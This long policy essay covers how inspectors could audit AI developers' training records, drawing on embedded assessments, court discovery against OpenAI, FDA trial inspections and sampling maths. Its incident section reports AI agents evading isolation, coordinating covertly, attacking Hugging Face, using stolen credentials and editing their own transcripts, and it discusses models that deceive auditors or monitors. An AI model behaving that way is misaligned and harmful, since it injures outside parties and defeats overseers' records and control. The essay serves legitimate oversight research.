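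They also propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This matters less for reconstruction than for other audits. If an inspector establishes that a company left a dataset out of a model's training, later changes at the company don't affect that finding. But the finding is only weak evidence about the company's next model, for which the same filter might fail.

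The scheme is meant for private auditors and gives them no legal powers. It guards against weak audits mainly through outside supervision of the profession, including accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

### Embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement closer to an inspection. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access comparable to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The evaluation organisation METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, and METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI that summer. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised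 an ongoing arrangement.

The main advantage of embedding evaluators is that they can investigate what they find. Someone testing a model through an external interface can only report that it behaved oddly, while an embedded evaluator can open the logs, ask the engineer who set up the system and test a fix the next day. Charnock and colleagues also think embedding can be more secure than remote access, because the developer can control the room, the machines and what leaves the building.

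They work through seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make.

| Choice | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of AI agents that work inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models |
| How to gather information | Infrastructure, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
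| How long to stay | Continuously, or in periodic reviews of flexible length until that is feasible |
| When to assess | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
| What to publish | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
| Where to take serious concerns | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually the government if those fail |

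The rule for additional requests may be the most useful part. A developer should give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. Most current arrangements instead require evaluators to justify their requests. A developer that refused to produce a job log would have to explain why, and the evaluators could mention the refusal in their report. The developer could redact sensitive details from the report before publication, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

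Embedding also helps with reconstruction, because an evaluator who is present during training could notice that nobody is saving the graders' inputs and ask for them to be kept. An FDA inspector arrives after the trial and has to work with whatever records the site kept. The recommended minimum does not include the datasets or the history of training jobs, though Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to expand beyond internal use of AI.

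Charnock and colleagues cite on-site checks in nuclear power, banking and meat production, which are close precedents. US rules require nuclear plant operators to give resident inspectors access equivalent to regular employees' and rent-free office space. But a nuclear operator must admit the inspector to keep its licence, while an AI developer that invited evaluators in can stop inviting them.

### Whole-lab inspection by rival states

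The most far-reaching proposal is that the United States and China could verify an agreement to slow AI development by sending inspectors into each other's AI companies. Choussat and Khoja (2026) suggest this in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, replying to critics who argue that neither country could verify the other's compliance without new technology, such as tamper-proof monitoring of chips.

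In what Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection, inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres. They could read, but not change, staff communications, work logs, code repositories and records of computing use. They could also question employees and watch them work. To search this much material for possible violations, inspectors might direct the company's AI agents or outside AI systems they trusted. Choussat and Khoja compare the inspectors' view to that of a chief information security officer, but without the power to operate anything.

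Inspectors would look first at the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were for prohibited research. They could measure how much a model improved after pretraining and see which abilities its training data targeted, since an agreement might allow training for safety or medicine but not for general coding ability. To find undeclared laboratories, the two governments would count the chips manufacturers had made and sold, compare the total with the number at declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use.

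Choussat and Khoja want to detect banned work, but an inspector with this much access could also reconstruct how a model was trained. They say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments, so giving inspectors a view of a laboratory could be as simple as granting read-only permissions. If so, developers would have to create fewer new records than a comparison with clinical trials suggests.

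This is plausible, but nobody has run such an inspection. Companies keep these logs for their own purposes, and staff may be able to edit or delete them. A log of 50 million GPU-hours is also of little use to an inspector if nobody can say which jobs fed into the released model. An inspector who relies on the company's own AI agents to search the records lets the company influence the search, as in an audit where the company picks the sample. Independent AI systems would be better, if they could run inside the company's network.

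### The case against deep access

**Trade secrets.** A training recipe is among an AI company's most valuable assets, and an inspector checking one claim would see a lot of it. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators will probably see more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident. They suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

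Drug regulation offers a stronger safeguard. Section 301 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime for an inspector to reveal a trade secret learned during an inspection or use it for personal gain. This lets the FDA inspect manufacturing processes that a drug company would never show a competitor. An AI auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement faces a lawsuit, which may not deter someone whose next employer would pay millions for the information. A law giving inspectors access to training records should probably include a similar criminal penalty.

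Choussat and Khoja argue that the secrecy is partly an illusion, because employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. This is a reason to doubt that an inspection would leak much more, but the added leakage could still be large. A rival that steals fragments has to work out how they fit together, whereas an inspector with full access could read the whole recipe in order. Rival states might both accept that risk in an agreement to slow down, but a company under ordinary domestic audit would not have that reason to accept it.

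Giving inspectors access to model weights creates a security risk. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person or machine with access gives an attacker another target. Most of the reconstruction work does not require the weights. The inspector can follow a chain of checkpoints by their hashes and read the manifests, code and data without opening a model. Replay does require checkpoints, but the inspector can run it on the developer's hardware and take away only the result. This is easier on site, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer on-site to remote access.

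The records are sensitive too. The list of virology papers that a developer excluded would help someone trying to make a pathogen, so an inspector might examine it on site and publish only the number of papers and the result of the search.

**Personal data.** Training data contains personal information from the web and sometimes from users' conversations with a model, and staff messages contain gossip and mentions of medical appointments. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list private information among the reasons companies resist giving auditors access. The problem is harder for clinical trial inspectors, who read medical records. In the US, the consent form must tell patients that the FDA may inspect their records, but investigators usually don't have to give the FDA patients' names.

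Almost nobody whose writing appears in a training corpus has agreed to let an inspector read it. The inspector can avoid most of this privacy problem by having a program search the data and opening only the documents it flags. For staff messages, the developer can tell employees in advance which channels an inspector may read. Neither measure is perfect, but an inspector checking whether a filter worked has little need to know anyone's name.

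An evaluator who spends a year in a company's offices will make friends and may start to see problems the way its staff do. They may also hope to work for the company one day. The pressure is greater if the company pays the evaluator's employer, which also wants the next contract. This dependence seems to me the most serious objection, because tighter security doesn't reduce it and a longer stay makes it worse.

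Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also impose waiting periods on people moving between auditors and AI companies. They call for urgent study of alternatives to having the audited company pay. The Illinois law forbids auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. It still lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, who will know that a harsh report could lose them next year's work.

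A hospital doesn't choose or pay its FDA inspector, who leaves after the visit. An AI developer could have visiting inspectors like this as well as embedded evaluators. The embedded evaluators would learn how the systems work and make sure the right records exist. The visiting inspectors, who had never worked there, would choose samples from those records. They would also check the embedded team, which might overlook a gap it had grown used to.

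Developers also have two practical worries. Inspections take up engineers' time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing this burden with standard contracts and a dedicated contact person. Inspectors may also uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and a court could order them to hand over their findings. Charnock and colleagues propose clear procedures for publication, redaction and compelled disclosure. A company worried about lawsuits has an incentive to keep fewer records, so a right of access needs to come with a duty to keep records.

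### Can data and computing power replace access?

An auditor might be able to make up for access a developer refuses by using more of other resources. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was, which stood in for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence and then its internal activations, one layer at a time.

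For each combination of resources, they recorded the best score that any of their probe designs achieved. They looked for combinations with the same score. If a probe with high access and few queries does as well as one with low access and many queries, one resource can substitute for the other. If extra queries never raise the score, they cannot substitute for access.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
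|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer that reports the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal activations |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first layer of internal activations, with modest gains from more queries and a larger probe |

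Access, data and computing power can partly stand in for one another, but how far depends on the question. An auditor looking for unequal treatment could accept less access in return for more queries, but one who suspects that the developer is manipulating the evidence should insist on access. Goyal and colleagues also found that when the probe was tested on a kind of lie that was not in its training data, more access did not always help, but a larger probe did.

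These experiments tested only models. Goyal and colleagues note that their method could extend to documentation and logs, but they did not try it. In reconstruction, some forms of access can clearly make up for others. A developer that saves fewer checkpoints can give the inspector more computing time to replay longer segments, and one that has lost its graders' inputs can let the inspector run the graders again on altered reasoning.

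Other records have no substitute, such as the number of episodes that exposed a model's reasoning to its graders, or the list of versions the company discarded. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. An inspector negotiating access could therefore give up some access to the model's internals more safely than access to the job list and the data.

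## What happened when outsiders examined a developer's records?

Two groups of outsiders have examined OpenAI's records closely enough to show what an inspection might be like. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied an incident at the company by invitation. Since 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and other publishers have been trying, with a US court's backing, to search its training data and users' conversations with ChatGPT.

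### An investigation by invitation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. Each copy of a model worked as an agent that was meant to be isolated from the others. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on what the investigators call a message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

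On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and the results. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the other for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, although the original plan allowed only two days. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

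The agreement limited the outsiders to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the software system that later held the message board. The agreement did not cover checking that claim.

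The agreement left out three questions that METR had earlier suggested an investigation like this should cover: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. To answer the last, the investigators would have had to reconstruct how OpenAI trained the model. The case therefore shows how well outsiders can work with a developer's records, but not how well they can trace a training run, because nobody tried.

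The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so staff collected the data they asked for. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

### How the evidence grew

The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. The investigators also had a copy of the message board.

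| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Share of random messages traced to a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | By searching for signs of known steps in the attack | Not measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | As before | 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Mainly by searching for the message board's name in transcripts from 7 to 13 July | 99 of 100 messages of all kinds |

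OpenAI's first method was a sensible way to understand the attack quickly, but it mostly finds agents that did things staff already knew about. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators compared the transcripts with the message board. Each message had been written by an agent, so a complete set of transcripts should show all of them being written. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could match only three of those 15 to an agent in the transcripts they held.

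Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could plausibly have been from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It also repeated the check with 2,000 random messages. About 300 of these were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those. Because the search missed some authors, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

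On 3 August, before anyone had these figures, the investigators had asked OpenAI for a broader set of data. They offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting the data would take substantial extra time. After the investigators sent a draft warning that they might be missing important events, OpenAI ran its larger check, collected far more transcripts and invited them back. OpenAI seems to have collected more because it saw the figure for what was missing, after the request alone had not been enough. A company that cared less about the published report might not have done the same.

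On the third visit the investigators repeated the check with 100 new messages. They found the exact moment when 93 were written and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity but, because many transcripts had gaps, captured a little over 90% of the activity itself.

The fuller set also changed their conclusions. After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been, but with nearly all the transcripts they could follow a project from one agent to the next. They also learned that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the logs fell short of an audit trail.

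A weakness of the completeness check is that OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, and a sample drawn from the board cannot include those messages. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same software system. The investigators thought this was about right but did not check it carefully. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the period the investigators were studying, so entries could have been altered in between, though the investigators thought this was unlikely to have mattered.

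Even so, the method would suit an inspection of training. An inspector could pick entries at random from a cluster's scheduling system and look for the matching run manifests. This works best if different people or systems keep the two sets of records.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. In the drug trial that Alfaro describes, time stamps showed that a doctor had entered patients' ratings after the infusion, which an inspector with only start and end times for the day would have missed.

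### Why AI agents did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 16 years to read them. The three people examining them had six days, so they had to delegate nearly all the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check because the messages made little sense without their context.

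Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made errors that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described an attacker's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the attacker was malicious and deceptive.

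GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but said they might not have noticed if it had. This conflict of interest would be worse in an inspection to find out whether a model had hidden something during training, because the model doing the analysis might be the one hiding it.

OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work. It raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. Its filters against hacking interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave the investigators an unfiltered version of the model. OpenAI's staff were cooperative, but a less helpful company could have slowed the investigation severely without refusing any request.

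Inspectors could use a model from another developer. They could also mix passages they had already read into the transcripts, count how many the AI agents describe correctly, and publish the error rate. However, a deceptive model might describe passages accurately when it recognised them as tests.

### Scope, time and redaction

Critics of the arrangement have a strong case that its scope was too narrow. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that their intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could examine neither. In September Fortune (2026) reported that other researchers, working from public traces, had found more of the agents' activity, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. So the excluded question about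 a broader pattern was important, and people with no access to OpenAI partly answered it.

Congress got less information than the investigators did. Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of similar cases. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about a German wiki that agents had hijacked. The EU AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's equivalent rule did not apply to the Hugging Face attack because it covers only certain kinds of severe harm. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did.

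The short visits also affected the results. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied the full message board late on the last day, so the investigators had almost no time to study it before writing their first draft. OpenAI's invitations to return made up for some of this, but the investigators still had to leave several questions open.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had included more than 100. To protect its intellectual property, it also removed some of the explanation of how the main model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that, except where the text says so, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because it warns readers about gaps they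 could not otherwise see, but they have to rely on the investigators' judgement of what is important. A report on an inspection of training would be about the kind of training details OpenAI removed, so the same right to redact could leave very little of it.

Wijk and colleagues say they accepted these terms because METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. They say they knew their report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in, and that this influenced decisions they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions and think the exercise set an excellent precedent.

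The terms for outside investigators had improved. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open model, a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve its post. In 2026 METR could describe the terms and flag important redactions, and OpenAI did not treat the request for more data as a reason to end the work. The investigators also learned a great deal that OpenAI's own account might have left out. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Advisers hired for that purpose are less likely to publish findings the company dislikes.

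Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that AI companies could allow far more access. Outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her view of what is possible seems right to me, but those makers answer to regulators. Without a regulator, METR's investigators had to consider, as they candidly acknowledged, whether the company they were writing about would invite them back.

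### Searching training data under a court order

The publishers suing OpenAI did not need the company's permission to examine its records. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other and question its witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. The New York Times sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of the newspaper's articles to train its models. The newspaper's lawyers wanted to know whether certain documents were in the training data, and an inspector checking the promise about virology papers would want to know the same thing.

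The fullest account of the search is the publishers' July 2026 motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), in which they asked the judge to punish OpenAI for obstructing them. They have an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but they cite court orders, letters and testimony throughout.

In February 2024 the Times requested, among other things, a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered instead to let the publishers inspect its pretraining data under a protocol that the two sides would negotiate, and they negotiated for months. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyer said that the company had no tools for searching the data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The judge described it as a very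 tightly controlled environment and ordered the two sides to set it up.

The law firms for the Times and the Daily News group had no offices in San Francisco, so their lawyers and experts flew across the country to use the room. The publishers say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI refused to install some software the publishers had sent in advance, and it shut down searches that were still running.

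On 20 November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines set aside for them. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. An engineer could easily erase files by accident, but an inspector whose only copy of the evidence is on the developer's machine cannot prove what was in it and may have to start again. An inspector should at least keep a second copy, along with the hashes, in a locked store on site that the developer's engineers cannot change.

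The publishers now argue that OpenAI could search its data all along. In June 2024 they received a list of search terms that included "Giraffe", which turned out to be the name of an internal project. Their lawyers got a full explanation only in April 2026, when the judge ordered an OpenAI employee to testify again after finding him badly prepared the first time. According to the publishers, he said the project had built tools for finding their articles in the training data, and that OpenAI had also collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

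OpenAI described the project differently. It told the publishers in 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that matched their request, and told the court that the project's analysis was designed to answer a different, though closely related, question. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a search. An inspector could avoid that dispute by asking early for every search the company has already run on its training data, and for the code.

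In May 2026 OpenAI added that the 78 million conversations had been on the machine holding the training data for inspection since April 2025. The publishers had spent months fighting for a dataset they apparently already had access to. They accuse OpenAI of either hiding it or not knowing it was there. Unlabelled records are of little use to an inspector. OpenAI had also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

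Litigation produced sworn testimony, which METR's interviews could not, but it was very slow. The publishers count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. A regulator that needed this much effort to check one dataset could not inspect many companies.

### The missing conversations

The publishers also wanted records of ChatGPT's answers, to see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI deletes many conversations routinely or when users ask, so in May 2025 Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling these disputes, ordered it to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

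The judge also had to consider whether the deleted conversations differed from the surviving ones. People who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the evidence, according to a proposed order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) on sampling the data. If so, even a large random sample of the surviving conversations would make copying look rarer than it was. A sample of training records could mislead in the same way if a developer kept the logs of successful runs and deleted those of failed ones.

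The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million. The publishers say OpenAI went on deleting logs despite the order. By their account, it replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say the replacements left out some of the conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. The duty to keep new logs ended as of 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the judge signed on 9 October.

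OpenAI then objected to handing over the sample, which OpenAI (2025) described as 20 million private user conversations. Privacy is a serious concern with such records, but the district judge rejected the objection. The sample OpenAI handed over in December 2025 contained 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, and Judge Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a more readable version in late January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. An inspector could ask to test a redaction tool on a few hundred records before the developer applies it to millions.

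In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs but put off deciding whether to punish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In their July motion, the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to accept that the logs would have shown substantial copying, and to make OpenAI pay for their time in the sandbox. Groups of authors with their own claims plan a separate motion about what the publishers call OpenAI's destruction of book-related data.

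METR had no remedy comparable to asking a court to assume the worst about missing records. Such a remedy, like the FDA's power to disregard data it cannot verify, would give a developer a good reason to keep its records.

In the lawsuit, a judge also decides what stays secret. In July 2025 Judge Wang refused to seal parts of court filings that OpenAI said contained sensitive technical and proprietary information, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). But much of the testimony about OpenAI's search tools is blacked out in the public copy of the publishers' 2026 motion.

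## How would inspectors choose what to check?

An inspector with complete access to an AI company could still read only a tiny part of its records, so what they can find depends largely on how they pick records. At OpenAI, METR's investigators did not learn how much evidence they were missing until they sampled messages at random. Drug regulators choose which hospitals to visit and which patient files to read there.

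### Choosing trial sites

The FDA can approve a drug without inspecting anyone. Alfaro says staff usually request inspections when a drug has a new active ingredient, or when a company wants to sell an existing drug at a new dose, to a new group of patients or for a new disease. Even then, the agency can inspect only a small proportion of sites, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication.

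FDA staff rank the sites with software called the Clinical Investigator Site Selection Tool. It calculates each site's risk from the number of patients enrolled, the results for the drug, complaints, serious side effects, departures from the protocol, and the time since the last inspection. Applied Clinical Trials also lists outliers, other irregularities in the data, the investigator's experience, and comparisons between treatment groups. Most of this information comes from a table of sites that the sponsor submits. Submitting the table was voluntary while the FDA piloted the tool, according to a request reproduced on the website of PHUSE, an association of people who analyse trial data.

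Enrolment and results matter because one site can decide the outcome of a trial. Suppose that in a trial of 600 patients, a blood pressure drug appears to lower pressure by 3 points more than a placebo does. If one site with 90 patients reports a difference of 14 points, the difference among the other 510 patients must be only about 1 point, so most of the evidence for the drug comes from that site.

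The tool counts departures from the protocol without weighing how serious they are, so a site with 40 late appointments could look riskier than one where a doctor found out which patients were taking the drug. Alfaro therefore lists factors that staff consider separately, including how serious the departures were, how much the site affects the main results, and any concerns the sponsor raised, for example by closing a site.

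Complaints can reveal problems that don't show up in the data. The FDA encourages any employee who hears of a problem with an investigator to refer the name to headquarters and recommend an inspection. The agency is also working with CluePoints, a statistical software company, on using patterns in sites' data to choose which to inspect. But if someone invents plausible patients, the data may show no unusual pattern, and a report from a nurse who noticed would be more useful than statistical analysis.

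The FDA normally visits two or three sites per protocol. If 5 of a trial's 100 sites had invented data, three sites picked at random would include at least one of the five only 14% of the time. Ranking sites by risk should improve those odds, but it also means that inspectors will probably skip a small site with unremarkable data. Picking one site at random as well would be sensible. Alfaro says that, depending on what inspectors find, staff may add more sites, inspect the sponsor or ask it for more information.

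### Choosing patient files

An FDA inspector at a large clinical trial site usually cannot read every file. Under the FDA's *Clinical Investigators and Sponsor-Investigators* (Programme 7348.811, 2008), a sampling plan generally sets a minimum number of files for each study, relative to the number of patients in it, that provides "a reasonable level of confidence" of finding any problems at the site.

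Drug companies have long tried checking everything. Their monitors visited trial sites and compared every value in the study database with the patient's file. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz et al., 2014) examined 1,168 trials and found that sites or sponsors had corrected 3.7% of the data after the first entry. Comparison with the files led to corrections to only 1.1% of the data.

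This is good evidence that monitors spent most of their time confirming correct values, but weaker evidence that the checks were useless. Staff may have entered data more carefully because they knew a monitor was coming, and a few of the corrections may have mattered a great deal. Full checking also cannot catch a doctor who invents both the form and the file, because the two will match.

A computer program can search every document in a training corpus, which no monitor could do with handwritten charts. An inspector can therefore check everything when the question is precise enough for a program to answer. Questions that require judgement, such as whether a grader rewards dishonest answers, still have to be checked on a sample.

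### How many records are enough?

Suppose a share p of the records is bad, and the inspector draws records at random. Each draw misses the bad ones with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance c of drawing at least one bad record, the inspector needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of records that are bad | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Draws for a 99% chance |
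|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one record with a given problem, an inspector needs a random sample of about 3 divided by the share of records that have the problem. If the problem is ten times rarer, the inspector needs about ten times as many records.

An inspector needs barely more samples from a very long list of records than from a moderately long one. If 1% of records have a problem, an inspector needs 299 random draws from ten billion records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and about 294 from ten thousand. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's sample of 100 came from a message board that left behind about 1.2 million file fragments. The sample would have been hardly more informative if the board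 had been a hundredth of the size.

With a short list, the inspector should count exactly, because every good file they read makes the bad ones a larger share of what is left. Suppose a site has 200 patient files, the doctor fabricated five of them, and the inspector reads 30. The inspector misses the fraud if all five are among the 170 unread files, which has a probability of

(170 × 169 × 168 × 167 × 166) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.44.

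The inspector therefore finds at least one about 56% of the time. Reading 60 files raises this to about 84%. A 95% chance requires reading 90 files, where the simpler formula would have given 119.

These numbers hold only if the inspector recognises a bad record on reading it. If the inspector would notice only half of the bad records, finding a problem in 1% of records takes 598 draws instead of 299. If the records are forged well enough that the inspector would notice only one in twenty, it takes about 6,000. Inspectors may therefore gain more from checking each record against other sources than from drawing a larger sample.

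A clean sample also supports only a limited conclusion. An inspector who samples 59 manifests and finds them all good can report that, if 5% or more of the manifests were bad, the sample would very probably have included a bad one. A company might prefer the report to say "inspectors found no problems in the manifests", which is true but much less informative.

### What to draw from in a training pipeline

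Inspectors could sample a training pipeline by at least five kinds of unit, each suited to a different question. In a clinical trial, the sampling units are fairly obvious, since patients belong to sites.

| Sampling unit | Useful for finding out | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document | How common a problem is across the corpus, such as personal information that the filter failed to remove | A few forbidden papers among billions of documents |
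| Dataset | Whether each source matches its description and licence | A problem in a small part of one dataset |
| Reinforcement-learning task | Whether graders rewarded what the developer says they rewarded | A fault that appeared in only one version of a grader |
| Training job | Whether staff keep complete manifests | The few jobs that used most of the computing power, unless the sample is large |
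| GPU-hour | What most of the computing power was used for | Small jobs, however harmful |

A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 15 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. If 1% of them contain someone's home address, a random sample of 299 documents will probably include one. But if the filter missed 500 virology papers, an inspector would have to draw about 90 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding one, so random sampling is impractical for checking whether the developer removed them all.

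**Datasets.** A developer might use 300 datasets, few enough for the inspector to sample every one. Drawing 59 documents from each would give 17,700 documents, or nearly 1,000 hours of reading for one person. If the inspector instead drew 17,700 documents from the whole corpus, a dataset that supplied 0.001% of the documents would most likely contribute none. Sampling each dataset separately requires no extra reading and ensures that the inspector checks even the smallest ones.

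An inspector checking reinforcement-learning tasks could sample either the attempts or the environments that produced them. One error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's attempts, so a random sample of 36 attempts would have had a 95% chance of including an affected one. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one in 10,000 attempts, so the inspector would need to sample at least 30,000 for the same chance, which is too many for a person to read.

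A fault in a grader's code will often affect every attempt that the grader scores. If one environment out of 400 has such a fault, an inspector who reads attempts from 100 random environments will find it a quarter of the time. An inspector who reads one attempt from each of the 400 will find it every time, as long as the grader did not change during the run. If it did, the inspector needs to read one attempt scored by each version.

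**Training jobs.** Suppose a company's log lists 10,000 jobs, and the 50 largest used 90% of the computing power. An inspector who drew 30 jobs at random would have about a 14% chance of getting even one of those 50. Nearly all the jobs drawn would be minor experiments. The sample would still help the inspector judge how well staff keep records, because researchers are probably most careless about recording the jobs they consider unimportant.

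### Drawing GPU-hours

To sample by GPU-hour, the inspector numbers every GPU-hour in the log, job by job. If the log contains 44 million GPU-hours, the inspector draws a random number between 1 and 44 million and checks the job that used that GPU-hour. Financial auditors sample invoices by dollar in the same way, so a $10 million invoice is a thousand times as likely to be picked as a $10,000 one.

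If inspectors draw jobs at random in proportion to the GPU-hours each one used, a job with a share s of the total comes up at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. In 30 draws, a job that used 10% of the total would have a 96% chance of coming up, and a job that used 1% would have a 26% chance. If the 50 largest jobs together used about 90% of the total, about 27 of the 30 draws would land on them. If one pretraining job used half of the total, about 15 draws would land on it. Repeated draws of the same job are partly wasteful, but each one also picks out a moment in the run, so the inspector could use them to choose which segments to replay.

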